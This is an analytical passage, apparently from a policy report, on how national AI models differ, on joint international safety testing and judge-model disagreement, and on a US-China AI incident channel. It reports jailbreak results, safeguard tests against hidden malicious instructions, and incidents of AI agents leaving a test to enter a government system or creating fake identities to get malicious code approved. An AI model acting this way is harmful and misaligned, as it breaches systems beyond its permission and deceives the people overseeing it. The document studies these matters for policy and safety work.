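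Asmolov argues that AI makes this worse by concentrating the power to decide what is credible. When volunteers check a claim together, readers can see them disagree, but a model gives one answer, often in a neutral tone, and a government can influence its training data and behaviour. If each country builds such models into its fact-checking, Asmolov expects the systems to produce "incompatible truths", so that two people who each check a claim carefully could disagree more afterwards.

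Asmolov's examples come mainly from Russia and China. Besides DeepSeek's refusals, he points to Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT, which heavily censor discussion of the war in Ukraine. Each country's models also seem to protect the other's government. Russian models restrict discussion of Chinese domestic politics, and Chinese models do the same for Russian politics. Asmolov also quotes the head of the Russian news agency TASS as claiming that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information.

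Asmolov acknowledges that the evidence "remains partial", and that the TASS statement shows what Russian officials want people to think, not that the system works. Much of the evidence on the models comes from journalists' tests, and none of it shows what users believe afterwards. Asmolov also cites reviews that found only modest effects from fact-checking, partly because people reject corrections that threaten their identity. If ordinary fact-checks rarely change minds, official ones may not either. They could still harden existing divisions, because supporters of a government can use them to dismiss its critics.

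Asmolov proposes that models present competing accounts instead of judging between them. An answer would separate verified facts, contested interpretations and the assumptions behind each side's account. On Tiananmen, for example, it could state that soldiers shot civilians and then explain how each side interprets the shootings. He does not treat all claims as equally valid, and he calls the proposal exploratory and largely untested.

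The difficulty is deciding which claims count as verified. Beijing and Washington could use the same three-part format and still put the shootings in different parts. China's content rules also make it risky for a Chinese company to show the account that Beijing rejects. The proposal would therefore be easiest to adopt in the countries that need it least. It could still help a French or Indian developer whose model has picked up one government's wording by accident.

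### Three reasons to doubt the fear

Publics in different countries disagreed about history long before chatbots. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* finds that Russian state media articles on Crimea stress who controls the territory, while Ukrainian ones stress who legally owns it. A Russian who hears the first view from a chatbot has probably already heard it on television. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's answers should be compared with the information people would otherwise have got. By that standard, even a slanted model can be an improvement. In Samokhodskyi's test, a Russian who switched from Yandex's Alice to DeepSeek would have got fewer Kremlin talking points. Waight and colleagues warn, however, that governments now have an extra reason to control their media, because doing so may also influence the models.

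Models can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which it talked people into them. An accurate model could therefore bring people's beliefs closer together, even across borders. But a model's country of origin can affect whether it corrects a false claim. In a NewsGuard test that Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) describes, Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Western ones, partly because the Chinese chatbots refused more questions. The people who most need these claims corrected may be using Chinese chatbots.

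The opposite danger is that a few similar models make everyone think alike. Haslett and colleagues found American-like values in Chinese models as well as American ones, and the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and China, have called for national models to counter Western dominance. According to Asmolov, supporters of such models see them as protection against cultural uniformity. Both fears could be correct, since models might make people's views on family or fairness more alike while making their views on Taiwan more different. But the evidence for uniformity, like the evidence for division, concerns what the models say, not what their users come to believe. Uniformity is also the smaller problem for safety cooperation, because two countries that share a mistaken belief can still sign an agreement, although it may be a bad one.

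### Officials

Officials may be more likely than the public to use models that their own government approves. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, according to IANS. Under Russia's new law, the government will decide which sensitive uses require Russian models. Кодачигов reports that foreign systems already used for these purposes can stay until 2032 if all their data remain in Russia. The United States sets political conditions on the models its agencies buy. These rules make it likely that officials in rival states will use different models.

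There seems to be no published evidence on how much Chinese, Russian or American intelligence analysts rely on domestic models when they assess another country, or on whether the models change their conclusions. The persuasion experiments don't show what officials use the models for. They recruited ordinary participants online, and their results may not apply to a specialist who has spent twenty years studying China.

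Officials also have sources the public lacks. Chinese officials, for example, have long received internal news bulletins that are less censored than the public press. An experienced analyst is unlikely to base a view of Taiwan's government on one answer from Qwen.

The greater risk may be in routine work. An analyst who has no time to read 200 pages of foreign documents will rely on a model's summary. If the summary leaves out a paragraph that embarrasses the analyst's own government, the omission can affect a decision even if nobody believes anything false. Checking a sample of the originals would catch some of these omissions, as would running the same documents through a model from another country, if security rules allowed it.

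Public opinion can also limit officials who know it is mistaken. A negotiator might privately accept that an accident began in a domestic laboratory, but find this hard to admit if the public has read in the press and in chatbot answers that foreigners caused it. Models can have this effect just by reinforcing what the public already believes.

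## Joint safety testing across countries

Partners in a joint evaluation must agree on which harms to test for, how to ask about them and what counts as a dangerous answer. National differences between models can disrupt these agreements when a test covers political content or when one country's model grades the answers. In tests of technical skills, the recorded problems are more ordinary, and testers have fixed some of them by sharing code and logs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from governments that are friendly with each other. There seems to be no published safety test that Chinese and Western government bodies designed or ran together.

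### The network of safety institutes

The main forum for joint testing is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, according to its *Mission statement* (2024). The countries, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

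In December 2025 the members changed the network's mandate and dropped "safety" from its name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A narrower focus on measurement could suit rival governments, which can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills without agreeing on what a safe model is. But members also have national aims. The US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the network's discussions continued.

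The network's members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to make results comparable, including how to run a model and score its answers. The network does not seem to have published another joint exercise since July 2025.

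The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention joint testing. However, experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

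### Three exercises among friendly governments

The first exercise showed how easily testers can get different results from the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the American institute also tested it in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that in mathematics, Singapore's team measured a score of 89.9 percent, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4.

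The three teams exchanged code and output logs to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answers. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. In reading comprehension, the American score was 9.4 points above the British one. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions.

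None of these gaps had anything to do with politics or national values. But rivals that refused to exchange logs could not have known this, and each might have suspected the other of manipulating the test.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, then gave them to France's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language graded the answers.

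The judge model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named person. The tested model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

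The models themselves also behaved differently across languages. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different grades, the cause was a real difference in content more than 80 percent of the time. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, although English privacy safeguards were weaker than those in some other languages.

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, which tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents performed in nine languages on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. An agent might have to refuse to find a fake passport or ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The safer agent passed 46 percent of its tasks on average, and the other passed 23 percent.

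Two judge models graded the agents' work and disagreed with human graders more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the increase is not an exact measure of how much harder agents are to grade.

Both judges were generally more lenient than the human graders, but they were stricter in Mandarin. This could reflect a quirk of the judges or of the few people who graded the Mandarin tasks. It does not show a national bias, because the network kept the models anonymous, so readers cannot tell where they came from.

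Rival testers can use these results as a baseline. If a Chinese and an American judge disagreed on 15 percent of answers in Mandarin, the disagreement might have little to do with politics, since judges already disagree with people that often when no rival government is involved. The exercises also show that cooperation can be incomplete even among allies. The report on the third exercise lists participants from every network member except the United States.

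### Where national differences can enter a test

Partners must first choose a list of harms, and some disagreements about harm seem technical until someone grades the answers. Seah and colleagues mention tasks that graders found hard to classify, such as unblocking a website or sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In most countries, unblocking a website might be harmless or mean evading a parent's or employer's controls. In China it could also mean evading state censorship, so a Chinese grader and an American grader could follow the same instructions and reach different verdicts.

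The judge models had to decide whether each task was malicious before grading the agent, although the testers already knew the intended answer. In one case, the judges classed a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. As a partial remedy, the French team designed a prompt that left out this classification step. A joint test could do the same if the partners first agreed on how to classify every task.

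Translation can change what a question tests. In the second exercise, Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping to copy the poem there would not be illegal. Translators of agent tests must also keep the tools consistent with the translated task. If the task uses a file's translated name and the tool still uses the original, the agent may not leak the file's contents only because it can't open the file.

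Refusals are hard to recognise across languages because politeness differs between them. Vij and colleagues found that models answering in French, Japanese, Korean or Farsi tended to avoid refusing bluntly. In Cantonese, the models sometimes steered the user towards a legal alternative, or said "you should not do that" instead of "I will not". A judge that looks only for explicit refusals could count such answers as compliance. The Chinese models that gave evasive answers to political requests in Chinese would pose the same problem.

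Testers can also disagree about whether a refusal is good. A model scores higher on ELBench for refusing requests that break China's political norms, but lower on Aleph Alpha's test for refusing political questions. A combined safety score would make no sense, even if both sets of testers counted refusals perfectly.

The judge model is another source of difference, because its developer's choices can affect every grade. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers have people check at least some answers in each language. Its questions for researchers include whether they have considered the human graders' biases and conflicts of interest. In a joint test by rival states, they would also need to consider each grader's employer, since a government scientist may not be free to call an official position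 false.

### Political content in safety evaluations

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, covering both their political answers and their security failures. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

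The four-to-one ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading official talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions and reported that it agreed with about 7 percent of the party's talking points in English and about 26 percent in Chinese. Because the two tests used different questions, these figures do not show that Kimi is more biased than DeepSeek.

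The jailbreak test measures something different from the political test, so a Chinese engineer could rerun it without accepting anything the US government believes about Taiwan. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it harder to treat the evaluation as neutral science when he contrasted American AI with "adversary AI" in the announcement and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes how the State and Commerce Departments also scored Chinese models on how closely they followed Beijing's talking points.

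Chinese rules also treat political content as a safety matter, but under them a model can fail by departing from official positions. In the draft standard on training data that CSET translated, the appendix of risks lists content that violates "socialist core values" first, followed by discrimination and commercial violations. The final standard for AI services, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (2025) and the Standardization Administration, mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

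Even the word "safety" is ambiguous in translation, because the standard's term, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. Its Chinese authors chose "security" for the English title, while CSET's translators usually chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents. A joint test plan would therefore need to list specific harms.

The standard also applies its 90 percent pass mark to all 31 listed risks together, which combines very different failures. Suppose one model gives 110 politically forbidden answers out of 1,000, another gives 90 discriminatory ones, and neither has other faults. The first would score 89 percent and fail, and the second would score 91 percent and pass. A foreign tester who saw only these rates could not tell what either model had done wrong. Separate results for each risk would solve this problem.

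ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. CAICT has anonymised most of its reported results, so outsiders cannot easily compare its findings on particular models with CAISI's.

CAISI's recent reports suggest that politics and technical safety can be separated in practice. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it covered only capabilities and cost, although other tests have found the model strongly pro-China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the company formerly called Zhipu, covers capabilities, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. The reports do not explain the change, and CAISI could still be testing political answers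 without publishing the results.

### Do judges from different countries disagree?

Direct evidence on this question is scarce. In *Geopolitical Parallax*, Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025) compared how Chinese and Western embedding models assessed news articles. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. For each model, the researchers trained simple classifiers on 658 articles that people had rated for qualities such as fluency, subjectivity and emotion. They then applied the classifiers to articles that another AI model had written about Palestine, China and the United States.

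The Western models rated the same articles about Palestine as about 11 percentage points more likely to be subjective than the Chinese models did. The Chinese models gave slightly higher scores for novelty and descriptiveness. Across all the qualities, the average gap was only about 3 points.

The researchers also found that Chinese models rated the quality of articles about the United States 9 points lower than Western models rated that of articles about China. This is much weaker evidence of bias, because the two groups rated different articles, and the ones about the United States may have been worse. The grouping of models is also questionable, since the "Chinese" group includes models from Jina AI, a company based in Berlin.

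The study therefore gives some reason to check judges from different countries against each other, but it does not show that they would disagree about safety. All the articles were in English, and the models never had to judge whether an answer was dangerous. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, some models changed their ratings when they were told a statement's source, which suggests that testers should hide which country's model produced each answer.

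Partners could measure disagreement directly by giving the same transcripts to a judge from each country. In an invented example, an American judge A and a Chinese judge B both label the same 100 transcripts safe or unsafe.

| Invented labels | 50 political transcripts | 50 cyber transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 25 | 35 |
| Both say unsafe | 8 | 12 |
| Only A says unsafe | 13 | 2 |
| Only B says unsafe | 4 | 1 |
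| Observed agreement | 66% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54% | 61% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.85 |

Simple agreement can be misleading, because two judges that label most transcripts safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

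Judge A labels 42 percent of the political transcripts unsafe, and judge B labels 24 percent unsafe. If they assigned these labels independently, both would label about 10 percent of transcripts unsafe (0.42 × 0.24) and about 44 percent safe (0.58 × 0.76), so they would agree on about 54 percent by chance. They actually agree on 66 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.66 - 0.54) / (1 - 0.54), or about 0.26. The same calculation for the cyber transcripts gives 0.85.

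This contrast would support separability. The partners could use either judge for most of the cyber test and ask people to settle the three disputed transcripts. They could leave out the political answers or report each judge's verdicts on them separately. Pooling all 100 transcripts would give 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.53, which might lead the partners to distrust the whole test even though most of the disagreement came from half of the transcripts.

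With only 50 transcripts of each kind, the 95 percent interval for kappa would run from about 0 to 0.54 for politics and from about 0.68 to 1 for cyber. Kappa depends on how common unsafe answers are. If the judges agreed on 47 cyber transcripts but rated only one of those 47 unsafe, kappa would fall to about 0.37, even though agreement would still be 94 percent.

Two other problems are more serious. First, a low kappa on politics would not prove that nationality caused the disagreement, because two American judges might disagree just as often. The partners would also need to compare pairs of judges from the same country. Second, judges with a high kappa on cyber could be making the same mistakes. In the network's exercises, judge models often accepted answers that gave a warning and then harmful help. Two judges with that weakness could agree almost perfectly and miss the same dangerous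 answers, so people would still need to check some of the transcripts on which the judges agreed.

### Tests limited to cyber, biological and chemical dangers

A joint test without political questions would avoid the subjects on which national models differ most. Some cyber tests also don't need a judge. In Cybench, which the network used in 2025, an agent must break into a system and recover a hidden piece of text. Software can check whether the agent found the right text, so political views don't affect the result.

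The problems in the network's cyber tests were technical. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that bugs in the simulated computers affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed in July 2025. When testers increased the randomness of the models' output, one model became less accurate and the other hardly changed. Engineers from rival countries could investigate such problems in the same way as engineers from allied countries.

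CAISI has already reproduced some Chinese results without a formal agreement. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and obtained the scores that Z.ai had reported on a science test and a mathematics test. It did the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the science test. This is probably the best available evidence that testers in the two countries can agree on technical facts, but it was possible only because the developers had published the models' weights.

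CAISI and DeepSeek still disagreed about how good V4 Pro was overall. DeepSeek's results put it level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. Most of this gap seems to come from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and kept some private so that developers could not train on the questions. This makes the results harder to game, but DeepSeek cannot check the results of the private tests. The dispute is technical and does not depend on differing views of history or values.

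Test results also depend on how hard testers try to get a good performance from a model. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A government that wanted a rival's model to look weak, or its own to look harmless, could make less effort. The partners could guard against this by agreeing on prompts and settings before seeing any results.

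Tests of safeguards are harder to separate from values than tests of skill are. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on software. CAISI treats this as a gap in the model's safeguards, but a developer could argue that the model should help, because defenders also write such attacks to prove that a flaw is real. The partners would have to decide how much evidence of bad intent should lead a model to refuse.

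Biological and chemical tests also depend on where the user lives. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do. The same answer may be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The forum also recommends a separate baseline for what people can find by searching the web in each language. China's internet controls could make this baseline differ between users in Shanghai and Taipei, even though both read Chinese.

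Political content could still affect technical tests indirectly. Hirundo found that Qwen wrote less secure code for some clients than for others, and CEIAS, in its work on political spillovers, discusses research by the security company CrowdStrike on insecure code from DeepSeek-R1. A joint cyber test that used only neutral clients would miss this fault. Testers could add a second version that changed only the client's name, if both governments would accept a client such as a Hong Kong democracy group.

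Secrecy may be the larger difficulty. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains information that could help someone make one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that export controls may restrict who can handle such questions in different countries, and that every translator or grader could leak them. Members of the network have also discussed withholding sensitive biological and cyber material from published evaluations. Governments can therefore often share the least about the dangers on which judges from rival countries might agree most easily.

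Public cyber tests are a practical place to start. American and Chinese testers could run the same test on open-weight models from both countries, exchange logs and trace the causes of any differences, as American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024. For biological tests, governments could begin by sharing methods and overall scores while keeping their most dangerous questions secret. But each government would then have to trust scores it could not fully check.

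## Sharing reports of AI incidents between rival states

Testers can postpone a joint evaluation until they agree on its wording, but a government that finds a foreign AI agent inside one of its networks may have only hours to respond. It mostly needs technical facts: which computers the agent reached, what it copied and how to stop it. These facts don't depend on politics or history, so premise 4 (that safety cooperation needs the facts that are lost) looks weak here. Differences between models could still affect how each side names an incident, translates the report and judges what the sender intended.

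### Two texts of one agreement

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The US government published a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published a list of eight points, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each text has three sentences on the dialogue and the channel, and the two passages are almost identical except for the name they use for the technology.

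| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The different names probably reflect Trump's taste more than a disagreement, in which case an SI incident is the same as an AI incident. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (IANS, 2026) reports that Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations that all US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026,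 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text does not use it.

A government could still use the name to avoid an embarrassing report. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, so the government could argue that its model fell short of that. One sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

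"Incident" is harder to define. The Chinese version of the agreement, as given in the headline of Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses *shijian*, which can mean any event, harmful or not. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the agreement from the news site China Economic Net, lists AI's risks as false information, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious use. It does not bind the government, but it shows how broadly a Chinese reader can understand the subject.

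At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked whether China was changing its position on the scope of AI cooperation, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The reporter said that China had earlier preferred a broad approach, including ethical guidelines, while the United States focused on safety and warnings between particular parties, and that the new arrangement looked closer to the American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

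### What Bessent described

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, has given the fullest description of it. On 20 September, before the summit, he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's account of the same talks mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

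Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes another aim from the speech, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

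If "its models" is read literally, each government reports on models from its own country. That works for a laboratory accident but leaves out some likely cases. Suppose criminals in a third country download Qwen, remove its safeguards and use it to attack an American bank. The model is Chinese, but Alibaba and Beijing might not know about the attack, and the United States would have more to report than China. The channel would be more useful if governments could also use it to ask questions.

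EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the two governments had not explained who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Staffing affects the other two questions. The Treasury can negotiate a channel, but it has no particular expertise in tracing an AI agent through a network. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. If an agent entered a military network, officials would first have to decide which channel to use.

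It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. EconoTimes found no announced date two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and IANS had suggested that "the next exchange" might refer to the leaders' own meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but Xinhua's account does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, but neither government seems to have published a staffing plan or a list of reportable incidents.

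### Four definitions of an incident

Each country already has rules on related subjects, and they show how differently the two sides could understand the word "incident". California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, applies to the largest American developers. A 2016 American presidential directive, PPD-41, covers cyber incidents in general. China has had a national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents since 2017. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published an international definition of AI incidents in 2024.

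| Definition | What it covers | An intrusion that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Theft of a model, or loss of control over it, that causes injury or death; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Probably not covered |
| PPD-41, "significant cyber incident" | Events likely to harm national security, foreign relations, the economy or public safety, among other things | Covered if the network is important enough |
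| China's emergency plan | Harm to networks or data from attacks, malware, faults or disasters; also the spread of banned content | Covered, at a level that depends on the damage |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | At least a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to such harm |

National norms affect what counts as an incident when content is banned. The Chinese plan includes "information content security" incidents, such as using the internet to spread prohibited information or incite rallies, although it leaves the response to a separate plan. If a widely used American chatbot gave Chinese users a frank account of the Tiananmen shootings, Beijing could class this as a security incident, while Washington would consider the model to be working normally. In this case, the two sides' models would give different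 answers about whether anything had gone wrong, as they do on safety benchmarks that include political content.

The two governments can avoid this dispute by defining incidents through technical effects. For example, they could agree to report every case in which an AI model gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other country, copies itself outside its developer's control or gives substantial help with a biological weapon. Officials could apply the first two criteria without taking a view on history. The third requires judging what counts as substantial help, and American and Chinese experts might disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with politics.

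A severity scale would help the recipient decide how quickly to act. The scale that goes with PPD-41 has six levels, from 0 to 5, while the Chinese plan has four. Matching the levels would not work, because each scale partly measures damage to the country's own interests. An intrusion into a small American clinic and one into a Chinese ministry could involve the same model and technique, yet receive very different grades. A joint scale could record the number of systems reached, whether the model is still active and whether anyone has lost an essential service.

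Reporting deadlines differ even more than definitions. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A Chinese ministry could therefore learn of an intrusion two weeks before the developer had to tell any American official, and the US government might appear to be lying when it truthfully denied knowing about it.

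### Evidence and intent

The recipient must be able to check a report. For an intrusion, the sender can provide the times of the agent's actions, the network addresses it used and the commands it ran. The victim can compare these with its own records, so neither side has to trust the other's account. Too much detail could reveal how the developer tests its models or how capable they are, so Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information.

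Intent is harder to check, because an accident and a deliberate attack can leave the same traces. A report can still change the recipient's estimate. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion has a 20 percent chance of being an accident, or odds of 1 to 4. It expects the other country to send a report after 90 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30 percent of deliberate attacks. A report is then three times as likely after an accident as after an attack. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance of an accident.

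Now suppose that every notice must include records that match the victim's, and an attacker would be willing and able to supply them only 3 percent of the time. A notice is then 30 times as likely after an accident as after an attack. This raises the odds of an accident to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88 percent, so most of the notice's value comes from the records rather than the assurance.

The same calculation shows a danger in announcing a channel before agreeing how to use it. Under the first set of assumptions, the other country stays silent after 10 percent of accidents and 70 percent of attacks. If no notice arrives, the estimated chance of an accident falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent. But the other country may be silent only because it does not know about the intrusion or thinks it falls below the reporting threshold. A vague agreement could therefore lead the affected country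 to mistake an accident for an attack.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. The risk is real partly because both countries' intelligence agencies deliberately break into foreign networks. Neither country would report such operations, even if an AI agent carried them out, so a channel can cover accidents but will never give a full account of what each side's agents are doing.

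### An agent that leaves its test

In June 2026, something close to the feared accident happened between allies rather than rivals, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. ChinaTechNews also mentions an Anthropic model that created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, an incident that became public in August. The Australian case is more relevant here because a company's test crossed a border into a government's system. As publicly described, it probably would not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt.

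In a hypothetical version of the same accident with a Chinese victim, an American laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills when a configuration error connects it to the internet. The agent enters a health insurance database in Chengdu and copies some files.

Detecting an incident depends on alarms and logs that track signs such as failed logins and unusual transfers. A model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan can monitor these as well as one that doesn't. The danger at this stage is delay, because the laboratory may want to finish its own investigation before telling Washington, and its lawyers may advise it to admit nothing. Incentives and distrust cause these problems, which would be the same if every laboratory in the world used one model.

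The two sides then have to decide what to call the incident. The laboratory's engineers call it a test that went out of bounds, while the database's operators, based on their records, call it a network attack. If each government asks its own model to grade the severity, the grades could differ, although the joint tests among friendly governments suggest that this can happen for reasons other than politics. The two sides would avoid much of the problem if an official from each filled in the same short form, with boxes for systems reached and files copied.

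Tracing the traffic to the laboratory is technical work too, although the trail may lead first to a rented server in a third country. Deciding whether the US government ordered the intrusion is harder. An analyst might ask a model whether the American explanation fits the logs, and the country where the model was trained could affect its answer. Germani and Spitale found that the supposed source of a statement can change a model's rating of it, so a model could discount a sound explanation because it came from Washington or accept a weak one because it came from Beijing. The analyst can guard against this by removing the sender's name before asking, but no model can prove that a government has withheld nothing.

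Translation is the clearest way for differences between models to affect incident reports. The Chinese word *ruqin* can describe a hacker's intrusion into a computer or an army's invasion of a country. A competent translator chooses the right meaning from the context, and so does a good model. Subtler mistranslations are easier to miss. A model might translate "unauthorised access" as "attack", or turn a Chinese request for an explanation into a demand. The two governments could agree in advance on a bilingual list of terms and have people translate anything outside it, which would take little work for a channel that carries a few messages a year.

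The reply depends almost entirely on trust. Washington has to decide whether to admit fault and hand over logs, while Beijing has to decide whether to accept the explanation privately or denounce the intrusion in public. Both will remember earlier cases in which the other side concealed something. A model may draft the reply and may insert a phrase its government favours, but a senior official will read such an important message before sending it.

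If the database were in Taipei instead of Chengdu, the technical facts would be the same, but the Americans would have to decide whom to notify. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and could object if it wasn't told, but telling Beijing before Taipei would offend the government that runs the network. The form's entry for the affected country would also be contentious, and an American and a Chinese model might fill it in differently. Premise 4 holds here because the report can't avoid a fact that the two sides contest. However, the dispute is much older than language models, and the diplomats would face it even if they wrote the report themselves. A form with fields for the network's operator and address, but not its country, might be enough.

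### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

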